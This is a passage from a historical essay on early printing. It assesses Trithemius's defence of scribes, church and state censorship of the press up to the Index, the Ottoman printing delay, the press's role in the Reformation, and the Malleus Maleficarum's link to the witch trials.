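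If each copy of an edition has a chance p of surviving, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of N copies survives is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The Bibliopolis figures imply that about 3 percent of all fifteenth-century printed copies have survived. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 23 paper copies survives is about 50 percent, the same as for a single parchment book with an even chance of survival. With 400 copies, the chance of losing them all is about one in 200,000.

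Real copies were not lost independently of one another. Pupils wore out whole editions of the same grammar, and people threw away cheap pamphlets once they were out of date. Gutenberg printed a German prophecy in verse, the *Sibyllenbuch*, in about 1452, and only half of one paper leaf remains. The formula therefore overstates print's advantage, but that advantage is still huge for a substantial book whose buyers scattered its copies across many towns.

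Trithemius's own treatise gives an example of writings that survived because there was a second set elsewhere. To encourage the monks of Deutz, he tells them about Rupert, a twelfth-century abbot of their house who wrote a great deal and built up a splendid library. He says the evils of the times had long since scattered that library, but most of Rupert's own works could still be found at the monastery of Siegburg because its abbot, Cuno, had arranged for monks to copy nearly all of them. Parchment had not protected the collection at Deutz. Trithemius tells the story to praise hard-working copyists and does not connect it with what a press could do.

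Trithemius's remedy was for scribes to copy useful printed books onto parchment so that the texts would outlast the printed copies. After he moved to Würzburg in 1506, he had a parchment manuscript of *De laude scriptorum* made from the printed edition. The manuscript and copies of that edition both survive.

### Books that printers would leave out

Trithemius predicted that scribes would always find something unprinted to copy, however many books were printed. He was right, and his own work is part of the evidence. His *Steganographia*, a book about secret writing that earned him a reputation as a sorcerer, circulated only in manuscript until 1606, ninety years after his death. Filippo's poem against printing took even longer to reach print. A huge number of letters, sermons, lecture notes and local records were never printed at all.

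Trithemius's forecast that some texts would remain unprinted was easy to get right, since a single one would have been enough. But he also wrote, correctly, that a scribe does not have to work on the printer's terms. A printer needed a few hundred buyers before a text was worth setting, while a scribe needed only one reader. Trithemius also said that nobody could easily find or buy all the printed books. He was right about that too, as some 28,000 editions existed by the end of the century.

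He did not say that monks would in fact fill the gap. He said they ought to.

### Careless printers and careless scribes

Trithemius complained that the printed books of 1492 were never on a level with handwritten ones, because printers mostly neglected spelling and decoration. Dorothea Salo's English translation, quoted in Purple Motes' *Trithemius on printing, scribes, and reason* (2012), renders this as a sweeping prediction: "Printed books will never equal scribed books". The Latin verb is in the present tense, so the sentence doesn't need to be judged as a forecast.

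If Trithemius's comparison is read as a forecast that manuscripts would stay ahead of printed books in spelling and decoration, he was wrong about spelling. Benecchi notes that printing later helped to standardise it, though she adds that a printed text was only as good as its corrector. (Historians also dispute the broader claim, which they call fixity, that print made texts stable.) He was closer to the truth about decoration, because handwritten books were becoming luxury goods and their makers spent more effort on ornament.

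The comparison was not quite fair, though, because Trithemius set the ordinary printer against an ideal scribe. In the next chapter he attacks the scribes of his own day as so lazy that they corrupt Scripture, and calls them forgers of Christ's decrees.

### What copying does for the copyist

Trithemius says a devoted scribe should keep copying even if printers published every book in the world. This part of his case therefore does not depend on any forecast about the press.

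Trithemius lists four benefits of copying by hand: the monk spends his time well, understands more as he writes, grows more devout, and earns a special reward in heaven. Trithemius argues that writing helps understanding because we linger over what we write and so imprint it more firmly on our minds. His Latin verb for "imprint" is the same one he uses for printing. Copying also kept monks indoors, and he thought that those who worked in the fields soon started gossiping about the wars of kings.

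Sales figures can't refute any of this, because they show how many people wanted printed books, and a monk who bought one got the text without the weeks of slow attention. Testing the claim about memory would require comparing monks who copied a text with monks who only read it. Nobody could test the claim about a heavenly reward, though Trithemius offers a miracle as evidence. He says that when some monks dug up the bones of a zealous copyist years after his death, the three fingers he had used for writing were perfectly preserved. Benecchi compares this story with an older tale by Caesarius of Heisterbach, in which an English scribe's whole right hand survives.

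Much of this praise of copying is older than the press. Heinzer traces it to Cassiodorus, a sixth-century Roman statesman who founded a monastery and told its scribes they were preaching with their hands. In 1423 the theologian Jean Gerson wrote a treatise also called *De laude scriptorum*, and Trithemius borrowed from it freely. Gerson wrote before Gutenberg's press, so not every argument in Trithemius's book should be read as a response to printing.

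### The monk and the machine

Popular accounts portray Trithemius as a monk fighting progress. Wondermark's *True Stuff* calls him a curmudgeon, and Techdirt's *A Fifteenth Century Technopanic About The Horrors Of The Printing Press* compares him to Nicholas Carr, a critic of the internet.

The historian Noel Brann argues in *A Monastic Dilemma Posed by the Invention of Printing* (1979) that Trithemius did not oppose printing in principle, saw it as a God-given aid to monastic learning, and was one of its "most vigorous Renaissance advocates". Heinzer agrees. Benecchi reports that a few German scholars have read the treatise as an attack on printing, but she finds that too simple and prefers Brann's view that Trithemius was addressing Benedictines rather than the world in general.

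His conduct supports Brann. History of Information calls the treatise "retrograde", but notes that thirty printed editions of his writings came out before 1501. Nineteen of the 53 editions that Benecchi finds for von Friedberg's press were works by Trithemius. In his chronicle of the abbey of Hirsau, he called printing a marvellous art. He finished that chronicle much later, so it is weak evidence for what he thought in 1492, but he was sending his work to von Friedberg by 1494.

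"Vigorous advocate" still seems a little strong for Trithemius, who told monks that printed books would soon rot. He used the press eagerly but misjudged how long printed books would last. His reputation as a curmudgeon comes mostly from people quoting chapter seven without describing the rest of his life. Wondermark took its quotations from Brann's biography of Trithemius.

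## Censorship and bans as predictions, 1470s to 1720s

Rulers and churchmen seldom wrote treatises on printing like Trithemius's, but they made rules for it, and most rules imply a forecast. A bishop who orders printers to show him their texts expects that some of them would otherwise print something harmful.

These forecasts are hard to score. If a ban worked, nobody can tell whether the harm would have happened without it. A ruler might also have named a harm only as an excuse for taking control of a trade. The most useful evidence is in the details of each rule: which harm its author named, whom he blamed, and which ways around the rule he tried to block.

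Most of these rules set up some form of licensing, which required an authority to approve a text before anyone printed it. Medieval authorities had usually dealt with bad books by burning them after they appeared, but there were exceptions. From 1342, professors in Paris could not give a lecture to the booksellers until the university had examined it, according to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Censorship of Books*, which takes the Church's side. The article argues that a general system of prior approval was unnecessary while books were few and only the learned could use them.

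### Cologne and the printers who might leave

The earliest known licensing of printed books took place in Cologne. A book printed there in 1475 carries a Latin note saying that the university had admitted and approved it. Hemels, in *Mahnmal statt Jubiläum*, a history of church censorship, takes this as a sign that someone checked the text before it went to press. Cologne also seems to have held the first trials. Hemels repeats a report of a 1478 trial of the author of an objectionable work, and a bookseller's description on the site of ABAA, an American antiquarian booksellers' association, credits the city with the first successful prosecution of printers. Neither account explains what the accused had published, so we can learn little from them about what the authorities feared.

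Pope Sixtus IV made a more explicit prediction in a letter of 18 March 1479. He praised the university for stopping people from printing, selling and reading heretical works, and gave it the power to punish printers and readers with church penalties. He wrote that printers who feared the university might move to other places, so it should tell the authorities there that his order applied to them too. He was right that fear of censorship would push printing elsewhere, but his remedy depended on those authorities wanting to help.

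The fate of one pamphlet suggests that the Cologne system had some effect. Printers there had issued five editions of a dialogue between a cleric and a knight, a veiled attack on papal power from about 1302. The city council apparently banned it between 1479 and 1483, and no new edition appeared in Cologne for about eleven years after 1478. But according to Hemels, the university stopped censoring from 1483 to 1487, and there was still no new edition in those years. Readers may also have lost interest after Charles the Bold of Burgundy died in 1477. The dialogue dealt with taxing church property, an urgent question in 1473, when Cologne needed money to defend itself against him.

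### Berthold's edict of 1485

Berthold of Henneberg, the archbishop of Mainz, issued a much fuller rule on 22 March 1485. Kawohl gives a long translation in *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*. Berthold praised the "divine art of printing" but complained that vain or greedy men were abusing it by translating books about the Mass and Christian doctrine into German and putting them in the hands of common people. He thought German was too poor a language for such subjects, so translators would have to invent words or distort the meaning. He also doubted that uneducated men and women could find the true sense of Scripture when even scholars bitterly disputed parts of it.

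He therefore forbade anyone to print or sell a German translation of any work until scholars in Mainz or Erfurt had approved it. Offenders faced excommunication, confiscation and fines. He also asked the council of Frankfurt to have one or two learned men examine all the books at the city's fair.

Berthold wanted to control the press rather than close it, and so did his ally Rudolf of Scherenberg, the prince-bishop of Würzburg, who had the edict printed and ordered priests to read it from the pulpit. In 1479 Rudolf had given three printers a privilege, an exclusive right to produce a prayer book for his clergy. Kawohl argues that he cared less about saving money than about getting correct, identical copies. (The clergy of Regensburg were less sure of the machine. In 1485 they proofread every copy of a new Mass book and thanked God for the miracle that all the copies matched.)

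The edict did not stop the trade in German Scripture. Augsburg belonged to Berthold's church province, and a printer there published complete German Bibles in 1487 and 1490.

### How close did Berthold come to foreseeing the Reformation?

Martin Luther published his German New Testament thirty-seven years after the edict. Berthold had identified the right technology, language and readers, though this doesn't establish that he foresaw Luther. He had also mentioned the letters of Saint Paul, on which Luther would build his theology, and understood that laypeople reading the Bible would run into questions that divided the experts.

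But Berthold was mostly describing something that had already happened. The printed translations he objected to were on sale, and printers had been issuing complete German Bibles since 1466. About eighteen editions appeared before Luther's translation, and the Church did not split, so German Scripture alone was not enough to cause a Reformation.

The fear was also older than printing. Church councils had restricted Bible reading in everyday languages at Tarragona in 1234 and Oxford in 1408. Berthold also had a recent reminder of popular revolt. In 1476 the shepherd and musician Hans Böhm had preached near Würzburg against the clergy, taxes and class distinctions, allegedly to crowds of up to 40,000, until the authorities burned him at the stake. Böhm relied on sermons and claims of divine revelation. When Berthold worried about religious disorder in 1485, he may simply have expected more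 of what he had already seen.

Berthold also misjudged who would cause trouble. He expected it from greedy translators and ignorant readers, and he trusted university scholars to prevent it. But Luther was a professor of theology who had studied at Erfurt, one of the two universities that supplied Berthold's censors. Luther's first great popular success was a short sermon on indulgences, which he wrote in German in 1518. Berthold's edict, as worded, would not have applied to it because the edict covered only translations.

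If Berthold was predicting that laypeople with German religious books would come to reject official teaching, he was right about the direction but underestimated the scale. He feared many small misreadings and gave no hint that a rival church would form. His claim that translators would "corrupt the sense of the truth" is too vague to judge, because a Catholic and a Lutheran would disagree about whether it came true.

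### Three popes and the whole Church

In November 1487 Innocent VIII extended licensing to the whole Church. He acknowledged that printing was very useful but thought it could do great harm by spreading works that were impious, scandalous or contrary to the faith. He ordered bishops to appoint examiners, printers to submit manuscripts to those examiners, and owners of condemned books to hand them over. He anticipated that local rulers might not enforce this, so he offered them half of any fines they collected.

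That forecast was sound, but the bribe was too small. Hemels notes that nobody resisted the order. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, it went unheeded, and only the archbishop of Cologne is known to have proclaimed it. Both accounts can be true if the order was not enforced, because nobody would have needed to resist it.

Alexander VI reissued the order in 1501 for only four German church provinces, Cologne, Mainz, Trier and Magdeburg. Bishops had to grant permission free of charge, according to History of Information's *Pope Alexander VI Confirms & Expands Censorship*. By limiting the order to Germany, he showed where he expected trouble. Luther's Wittenberg lay within the province of Magdeburg, but the choice is limited evidence of foresight because much of the early printing trade was also German.

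Leo X tried again for the whole Church in May 1515, at the Fifth Lateran Council in Rome. He complained that printers were selling books full of errors about the faith and attacks on people of high rank. He wrote that such books had already caused scandals and that he feared worse would follow. His warning is one of the few statements about the future in these rules, though it is too vague to count as foreseeing Luther, whose theses against indulgences came two and a half years later.

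Leo's remedy was again licensing. Printers who disobeyed faced excommunication, fines and the burning of their books. He also threatened examiners with excommunication if they charged a fee or caused delays, so he evidently expected both. Catholic authorities accepted the decree in principle, but it was little use against Luther, whose prince protected him.

Secular governments had other reasons to check books. In 1516 Venice appointed a scholar, Andrea Navagero, to review texts for their literary quality, which was close to what Perotti had wanted for Rome. By the 1540s the city was more worried about heresy. In 1545 it required printers to show an author's written consent to get a licence. *Commentary on the Venetian Decree of 1545 regulating author/printer relations* (Kostylo, 2008) suggests that one aim was to stop heretics from publishing anonymously. Historians often celebrate the law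 as the beginning of copyright for authors.

### A king's ban and a pope's list

In October 1534, opponents of the Catholic Mass put up printed posters in Paris and several other towns. The following January, after more such material appeared, Francis I of France banned all printing in his kingdom on pain of hanging. About six weeks later he suspended the ban and proposed a small group of approved printers instead. The ban would not have prevented the October posters, which were printed in Neuchâtel, outside France.

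Licensing had a similar weakness after Luther's break with Rome. It depended on printers accepting the Church's authority, and many no longer did. There were also too many new works to examine. Hemels argues that these problems are why the authorities turned from punishing printers to telling readers which books to avoid. The theologians of Paris issued a formal list in 1544, and those of Louvain followed in 1546.

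Paul IV's list of 1559 was the first to carry the title "Index" and the first that a pope meant for the whole world. It condemned about a thousand writings. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) reports that more than half of them contained nothing against religion and were listed because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Paul also banned anything the worst offenders might write in future, and any later book from a printer who had issued heretical works. He was predicting that anyone who had offended once would remain dangerous, whatever they wrote or printed about.

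Printers and booksellers protested, and in 1564 Pius IV replaced the list with a milder one. It came with ten rules that required bishops to have bookshops inspected and booksellers to keep a list of their stock. Portugal, Bavaria and what is now Belgium adopted the new list, but France and most of Germany did not.

### Measuring what the lists did

Becker and colleagues tested whether the lists worked. They matched the names of banned authors with a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed before 1651 and found that those authors accounted for 13.5 percent of the editions. For each list, they looked at towns within 500 kilometres of where it was issued, over the three decades before and after. They compared how often printers there printed banned authors and authors not on the list. If banned authors were printed less often relative to the others after the list appeared, the list was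 probably responsible.

This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed similar paths without a list. Their paths were similar before most of the lists appeared, but not before all of them.

The clearest results are for Paris, Louvain, Venice and Parma. After the Paris list of 1544, the chance that a town's printers would publish a given banned author in a given decade fell by 1.5 percentage points. In 2021 Becker and colleagues described this as a fall of about two-thirds, from a starting level of 2.3 percent. In the main text of a February 2023 draft, they call the same 1.5-point drop a fall of 23 percent, which implies a starting level of about 6.5 percent, though a footnote still gives "more than two-thirds". The 23 percent figure seems safer, but by either figure the list reduced the printing of banned authors without ending it.

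The estimates for Rome are mixed, and the drop in Spain was tiny. Becker and colleagues think the Spanish Inquisition had already scared printers away from such authors, so a list had little further effect.

The lists had more effect inside the state that issued them. In the 2021 estimates for Paris, Louvain and Venice, the drop outside the issuing state was roughly 40 to 60 percent of the drop inside it. The later draft overstates this difference by concluding that lists worked only in their own jurisdiction.

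Printing firms that had published authors who later appeared on a censorship list were also 30 to 50 percent less likely to print anything afterwards, and some probably closed. The drop was not statistically significant in the areas around Venice and Rome.

This evidence has some limits. Becker and colleagues treat an author as wholly banned even if a list named only one of his books. They also rely on cataloguers' identifications, so a printer who left a banned author's name off the title page could appear to have obeyed the ban. Finally, they measure only what was printed, which doesn't show what people read.

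### The Ottoman sultans and the missing decrees

If the traditional story is true, the Ottoman sultans were the most successful censors. Bayezid II supposedly banned printing on pain of death in the 1480s, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Printing in Turkish did not begin until the 1720s, more than 270 years after Gutenberg.

In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz looked for evidence behind this story and found very little. Nobody has produced the text of either decree. The story comes from European writers, notably André Thevet, a French royal geographer who wrote in 1584, about a century after Bayezid's supposed ban. Later authors repeated it and added motives, such as protecting scribes or keeping the people ignorant.

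Some of what happened under the sultans fits badly with a general ban on printing. Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Constantinople by the early 1500s, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. In 1588 Murad III protected European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic script, the script Ottoman Muslims used. A narrower ban, on printing in that script, could still have existed. Schwartz's argument does not rule out a ban, because documents get lost. But without the text of a ban, we don't know what harm the sultans expected, so we have no forecast to score.

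The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin (2012), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, attribute the delay to the sultans' interests. A ruler can collect taxes more cheaply if his subjects think he has a right to rule. Religious scholars helped persuade Ottoman subjects of this, and the scholars' influence rested partly on their control over teaching. Cheap books would have weakened that control, so a sultan stood to lose more than he gained by allowing them. Gunpowder didn't threaten the scholars' control, and the Ottomans adopted it quickly. In Western Europe, kings already depended less on the Church for their authority and had less reason to hold printing back. On this account, the sultans relented in the eighteenth century because they had found other sources of support.

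The terms on which Turkish printing began fit this theory well. Ibrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian-born convert to Islam who worked for the Ottoman government, asked permission to open a press. Ahmed III granted it in 1727, with a favourable ruling from the empire's chief religious authority, but barred him from printing religious books. The scholars therefore kept control of the texts that mattered most to them.

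The theory doesn't explain what happened next as easily. Printers rushed into Venice as soon as Johannes of Speyer's monopoly lapsed, but there was no such rush in Constantinople. Müteferrika published seventeen works between 1729 and 1742, mostly on history, geography and language, and he left nearly 3,000 unsold copies when he died, by the historian Orlin Sabev's count. His press then stood almost idle until the 1780s. Perhaps few Ottoman readers wanted printed books, and fear of the sultan had never been the main obstacle. Arabic script was also expensive to set because its letters change shape and join up. But Müteferrika was barred from the biggest part of the market, so his slow sales don't show how many people would have bought a cheap printed Quran.

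In a short work in favour of printing, Müteferrika predicted that it would make books affordable to rich and poor alike and revive learning among Muslims. He was right about the direction of change but much too early, because printing in Turkish did not become a large trade until the nineteenth century.

### Governor Berkeley's hundred years

In 1671 Sir William Berkeley, the governor of Virginia, answered a list of questions from officials in London. He thanked God that his colony had no free schools and no printing, and hoped it would have neither for a hundred years. His reason was that "learning has brought disobedience, and heresy, and sects into the world", and that printing had spread them, along with libels against the government. England itself required printed works to be licensed at the time, despite the objections John Milton had published in 1644.

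The implied forecast is that a press would bring disorder to Virginia. In 1676, when the colony still had no press, Nathaniel Bacon led an armed revolt against Berkeley and burned the capital, Jamestown. Keeping presses out had not guaranteed peace, though the revolt does not show that a press would have been harmless.

Berkeley's successors also tried to keep printing out of Virginia. When William Nuthead set up a press in Jamestown in 1682, the authorities soon stopped him. The colony had no lasting press until William Parks opened one in Williamsburg in 1730, 59 years after Berkeley hoped it would go a hundred years without one. By the 1760s, Virginia's newspapers were carrying attacks on British taxes. Berkeley would have felt that these attacks proved him right, and he did correctly predict the direction of printing's effect.

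### Where control worked

Virginia could keep printing out for decades because it was remote and had few towns. In most of Europe, a printer who ran into trouble could move, or a printer in the next state could take over his customers. The theologians of Paris relied on the Crown and the courts to enforce their decisions, according to Bridwell Library's *Censorship at the University of Paris*, and they also had to watch for books from Geneva and Basel. Because of their lists, Paris printers lost business to Lyon and other provincial towns, and to Holland. By 1582 the bishop of Vienna was judging books by where they came from, accepting those from Munich or Cologne and rejecting those from Wittenberg or Tübingen.

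Printers who obeyed the censors could prosper. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp published more than forty editions of a single approved prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*.

Places with strict censorship may have lost people too. In their 2023 draft, Becker and colleagues used biographies to trace where 32,156 notable Europeans settled. Towns that printed more forbidden books attracted slightly more notable people in the following decade, especially academics. Doubling the forbidden output went with an increase of about 3 percent. The link may not be causal, because a tolerant town could attract both scholars and daring printers. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2022) nonetheless concluded that censorship came "at the cost of losing creative minds". Their 2021 paper had also linked forbidden printing to faster city growth, but they dropped that analysis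 from the 2023 draft.

The largest estimate of lasting damage comes from a model of scholarship in Italy. In its simulations, banning 19 percent of nonconformist books was enough to cut the share of nonconformist authors from 51 percent in 1470–1550 to 24 percent in 1680–1750. Average output per scholar, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by 34 percent. About half of that drop came from the loss of the banned books, and the rest from talented people moving into safer subjects. Censors would not have seen the second loss, because it came from books that were never written. The exact figures are uncertain because plague and economic decline also hurt Italy in those years, and nobody can observe an Italy without the Index.

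## The Reformation and the witch trials: how far anyone saw them coming

Historians have linked printing to two upheavals far larger than anything the censors described. The Protestant Reformation split the Western Church after 1517, and the witch trials of about 1450 to 1750 led to some 45,000 executions. Among the rulers, Berthold of Mainz came closest to foreseeing the Reformation with his edict against German religious books, but the censors' rules contain nothing about witch trials.

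### Uniform worship and the angelic pope

Before 1517, many churchmen hoped that printing would make the Church more uniform. Local differences in prayer books and service books had long troubled them, and Eisenstein, in a passage quoted in Whiki's notes, says they were enthusiastic about print because it could standardise worship. Their enthusiasm implied a forecast that Christians would increasingly pray in the same words. The forecast was right about the churches that stayed with Rome, where Pius V imposed a standard printed missal in 1570. But it was wrong about Western Christendom as a whole, because much of northern Europe had left the pope's Church by then.

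Other people did expect trouble, and printers sold their predictions in large numbers. The most popular was a German pamphlet that went through fourteen editions between 1516 and 1525, twice as many as any rival prophecy. Green (2017) shows in *The Extract of Various Prophecies* that an unknown compiler put it together in about 1514, mostly from a collection the astrologer Johannes Lichtenberger published in 1488. Prophecies and astrological forecasts made up a quarter of the short German books that Green counts for 1516.

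The compiler was braver than most prophets, because he added dates to Lichtenberger's text. His main predictions can be scored.

- In 1516 to 1518 the West would win back churches lost to the Turks and to the Hussites, the followers of the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus. This was wrong.
- In 1522 to 1524 western Europe would suffer plague, famine, revolt and attacks on the clergy, until a reformer appeared and made the clergy poor again. This was partly right. The German Peasants' War broke out in 1524, and the rebels plundered monasteries. But the best-known reformer, Luther, had appeared before the troubles.
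- The reformer would restore unity, the Turks would fall, and peace would last until 1581. This was wrong on every count. The Turks destroyed a Hungarian army in 1526 and besieged Vienna in 1529.
- Hungary would come under a German king, who would retake Constantinople. A Habsburg did claim the Hungarian crown in 1526, but he held only part of the country and got nowhere near Constantinople.

The compiler also promised a pope of angelic virtue, followed by three more like him.

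His predictions of the revolt and the reformer are weak evidence of foresight. Preachers had been predicting a purge of rich clergymen for centuries, German peasants had rebelled several times in living memory, and he made so many predictions that a few were likely to come true. In Green's summary, the causes he gave were mostly planetary conjunctions and human sin. He did not include printing, although he was about to reach a large public through cheap printed pamphlets, as Luther later would.

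Luther wrote the preface to a new translation of Lichtenberger in 1527. He condemned the work as the devil's but admitted that it was sometimes accurate, according to Times and Seasons' *Making Sense of Prophecies (1)* (2021).

Prophecies like these may have encouraged people to act them out. Hans Stainberger, a bookseller from Zwickau in Saxony, was responsible for at least three of the six editions of 1516, and by 1520 Zwickau had become a centre of radical preaching. One of its preachers, Thomas Müntzer, later joined the Peasants' War. Green sees the parallels but thinks Müntzer had read too widely for one pamphlet to have shaped his ideas, and considers any influence on the town's other visionaries only a guess. Readers could also rescue a failed prediction by reinterpreting it. In 1525 the Nuremberg printer Hans Hergot reissued the pamphlet with a new ending, whose author wrote that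 the real Turks were Germany's oppressive lords.

### From six printings to 390

In October 1517 Martin Luther, a theology professor at Wittenberg, wrote ninety-five theses in Latin against the sale of indulgences, which the Church said reduced the punishment for sins. Historians still argue about whether he nailed them to a church door. Leppin and a co-author interpret the evidence differently, but both think either answer is possible.

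Printers soon issued the theses without waiting for Luther's approval. In letters of March and April 1518, he said he regretted how widely they had spread. He told Christoph Scheurl, a lawyer in Nuremberg, that he would have written them differently if he had expected it. Mullett leaves open whether Luther's distress was genuine. Luther had good reason to look innocent while the Church was deciding what to do with him, and by then he had also written a popular sermon in German on the same subject. But the theses themselves support his account, because they are short, technical and in Latin, and someone writing for the general public would probably not have chosen that form.

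Luther may have been surprised in March, but he had learned quickly by the summer. In *Printing, Propaganda, and Martin Luther*, Edwards (1994) counted every known printing of Luther's works in the German-speaking lands, except his Bible translations.

| Year | Printings of Luther's works | Share in German |
|---|---|---|
| 1517 | 6 | 33% |
| 1518 | 87 | 47% |
| 1519 | 170 | 63% |
| 1520 | 275 | 85% |
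| 1521 | 174 | 78% |
| 1522 | 248 | 95% |
| 1523 | 390 | 89% |
| 1524 | 232 | 91% |
| 1525 | 237 | 89% |

In old age Luther recalled that his theses had spread through all of Germany in a fortnight. All his writings together went through only six printings in 1517, before the surge in printing, so if he remembered correctly, people must have passed the theses on largely in handwritten copies and by word of mouth.

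Most of that flood consisted of pamphlets. Hans-Joachim Köhler, who led a project in Tübingen to collect them, estimated that German-speaking printers issued about 10,000 pamphlet editions between 1500 and 1530, almost three-quarters of them from 1520 to 1526. Luther wrote about a fifth of the total. A typical pamphlet had 32 small pages and no hard cover, so a pedlar could hide a stack of them under his coat. It cost about a third of a journeyman's daily wage, or as much as a hen.

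Luther's pamphlets spread mainly through reprinting. It was cheaper for a Strasbourg printer to reprint a Wittenberg pamphlet than for a Wittenberg printer to cart hundreds of copies across Germany, and no copyright law prevented it. Once a pamphlet sold well in one town, printers elsewhere had a reason to copy it, so Luther did not need to organise the distribution himself.

Edwards finds about five German printings of Luther for every one by a Catholic controversialist between 1518 and 1544. Counting only Luther's attacks on Catholics, he puts the ratio at five to three, though the totals in his tables make it nearly two to one. Many Catholic authors thought it wrong to argue about doctrine in front of ordinary people, so writing pamphlets in German undercut their own position. They also had trouble finding buyers. In 1524 the city council of Leipzig told its duke, a strict Catholic who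 had banned Luther's works, that local printers faced ruin because they could not even give their Catholic pamphlets away.

The duke's ban did work in Leipzig. Printers there had issued 156 printings of Luther by the end of 1520, more than those of any other town, but issued only 15 in the next five years. In nearby Erfurt, outside the duke's lands, the number rose from 4 to 161.

These totals make the Reformation look more predictable than it was at the time. Edwards warns that historians misread Luther's early readers because they know what came next. Until the summer of 1520, nearly everything by Luther that Strasbourg's printers sold in German was devotional, with advice on prayer, confession and marriage. A Strasbourg shopkeeper who had bought all of it would have taken him for an earnest pastor and had little reason to forecast a new church.

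### Luther and Foxe look back

After the split, Protestants decided that God had planned it and had provided printing for the purpose. Luther told his dinner guests that printing was God's last and greatest gift, and compared it to a flame that flares up before it goes out, meaning that the world was about to end. According to Eisenstein, other Protestants also celebrated the press as a sign that the last days were near and that the Antichrist, whether Turk or pope, would soon fall.

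Historians can't check this explanation, because nobody can observe God's reasons. Its timing is also suspicious, since Catholic bishops had already said that God sent printing to give them accurate missals. Luther's forecast about the end of the world was wrong.

John Foxe made the most famous prediction of this kind. He was an English Protestant who fled abroad under the Catholic queen Mary I and spent four years as a proofreader for a printer in Basel, so he knew the trade. In *Acts and Monuments*, his history of Protestant martyrs, first published in English in 1563 and later enlarged, he compared the world's presses to forts facing the pope's castle in Rome. He wrote that either the pope must abolish "knowledge and printing" or "printing at length will root him out".

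Foxe's forecast is fairly judged wrong, because neither of its two possible outcomes has happened. No pope abolished printing, and more than four centuries later the pope leads about 1.4 billion Catholics. The words "at length" don't rescue the forecast, because they set no deadline and could excuse it however long the papacy lasted.

Foxe overlooked a third possibility, that the papacy would adapt to the press. While he was writing, Rome was already listing forbidden books and letting approved printers make money from prayer books and catechisms. If Foxe had written only that the pope would lose a large part of his following because of printing, he would have been right, but by the 1560s that had already happened.

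### Would the Reformation have happened without the press?

Foxe's belief that printing greatly weakened the pope's position is easier to test than his prophecy. Jared Rubin, one of the economists behind the theory about the Ottoman sultans, compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not. Like Dittmar, he used distance from Mainz to allow for how printers chose their towns. In 2014 he reported that an early press made a city at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

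That effect is large, but the method is less reliable here than in Dittmar's study of city growth, because a town near Mainz was more likely to lie in or near the German lands where Luther's quarrel began, whether or not it had a press. Statistical controls can reduce that problem but can't remove it.

Dittmar and Seabold (2017), in *New Media and Market Structure*, studied what presses printed and how many firms competed. They collected records of more than 295,000 publications from 1454 to 1600 and sorted the religious ones into Protestant and Catholic by the language their authors used. Nearly 40 percent of the towns with printing had only one firm. In the others, rival printers often agreed not to compete.

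Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers to test whether competition mattered. When an established printer died, such deals tended to collapse and newcomers moved in, and the timing of his death had nothing to do with Luther. They found that German-speaking towns with more competition before 1517 went on to print more religious works, especially Protestant ones. Towns more exposed to Protestant print in the first years were then more likely to pass laws establishing the Reformation. They conclude that competition mattered more than merely having a press.

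They measured competition before 1517 because some towns later restricted religious printing in response to Luther, so using later figures would have confused cause and effect. But a printer's death could have changed more than the number of firms. The newcomers may have been younger than the man they replaced, for example, and keener on new ideas whether or not they had competitors.

Other historians doubt that printing could have mattered so much when so few people could read. Edwards puts literacy at about 5 percent of the German population, and perhaps 30 percent of men in the towns, where only a tenth of the population lived. Robert Scribner argued that most people met the new ideas through sermons, conversation, songs and pictures. Some scholars go further and say that most Germans were indifferent or hostile to the Reformation.

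Edwards accepts that the Reformation was mainly an oral event, but argues that the preachers got their material from print. Mattheus Zell, a preacher in Strasbourg, wrote in 1523 that he had already taught the ideas in his new book aloud to more than three thousand people. In one popular dialogue, a peasant who can't read has his son read to him. Edwards estimates that printers produced about six million copies of works by Luther, his allies and his opponents, or one for every two people in the Empire. That figure assumes a thousand copies per printing and covers about three decades, but even half as many would have been more than enough for every preacher.

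The objection that political support mattered more than printing is harder to answer. Luther survived because the ruler of Saxony protected him, and kings imposed the Reformation on England, Denmark and Sweden. Venice had many presses but stayed Catholic. The Hussites broke with Rome in the 1420s, before Gutenberg printed anything, and their church still existed when Luther was born.

The Hussite case is probably the best guide to what print added. The Hussite reform movement defeated the pope's supporters at home without a press, but it never won much ground beyond Bohemia and neighbouring Moravia, while Luther's ideas crossed half of Europe within a generation. Printing probably explains the speed and reach of the Reformation better than it explains why the break happened.

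### The inquisitor's handbook

The witch trials also have a famous book behind them, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, which began with a failed prosecution. In October 1485 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer put a townswoman named Helena Scheuberin on trial in Innsbruck. She had spat at him in the street and told people that he was in league with the devil. Broedel (2003), in *The Malleus Maleficarum and the construction of witchcraft*, describes how Kramer questioned her about her sexual history until the bishop's representatives asked him to stop. A defence lawyer then attacked his procedure, and the court threw out the case and released her and thirteen other suspects.

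Everyone in that courtroom believed in witchcraft, but they disagreed about what a witch was. The bishop's men were willing to prosecute someone for harming people by magic. Kramer thought witches were sexually immoral servants of the devil who threatened all of Christian society. He went to Cologne and wrote a long defence of his views, the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), which came out in about 1487. In it he explained what witches did and how judges should question and convict them. Broedel reports that by the middle of the next century educated men generally agreed on what a witch was, and he credits the *Malleus* with a significant part in this.

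In 2024 three sociologists tested whether the book also helped to spread the trials. They followed 553 cities in Central Europe between 1400 and 1679, about a quarter of which held at least one trial. For each year, they asked whether a city that had never held a witch trial was more likely to hold its first if printers had recently issued the *Malleus*, if nearby cities had recently held trials, or if the city was well connected by trade. The table shows how the odds of a first trial changed. In the first three rows, each factor rises from its average to one standard deviation above it, which for the *Malleus* means a rise from about one edition in the previous ten years to nearly three.

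| Circumstance | Odds of a first trial |
|---|---|
| More editions of the *Malleus* in the previous ten years | 30% higher |
| More direct trade links to other cities | 27% higher |
| Stronger trade links to well-connected cities | About 13 times as high |
| Free or imperial city, largely governing itself | Nearly 6 times as high |
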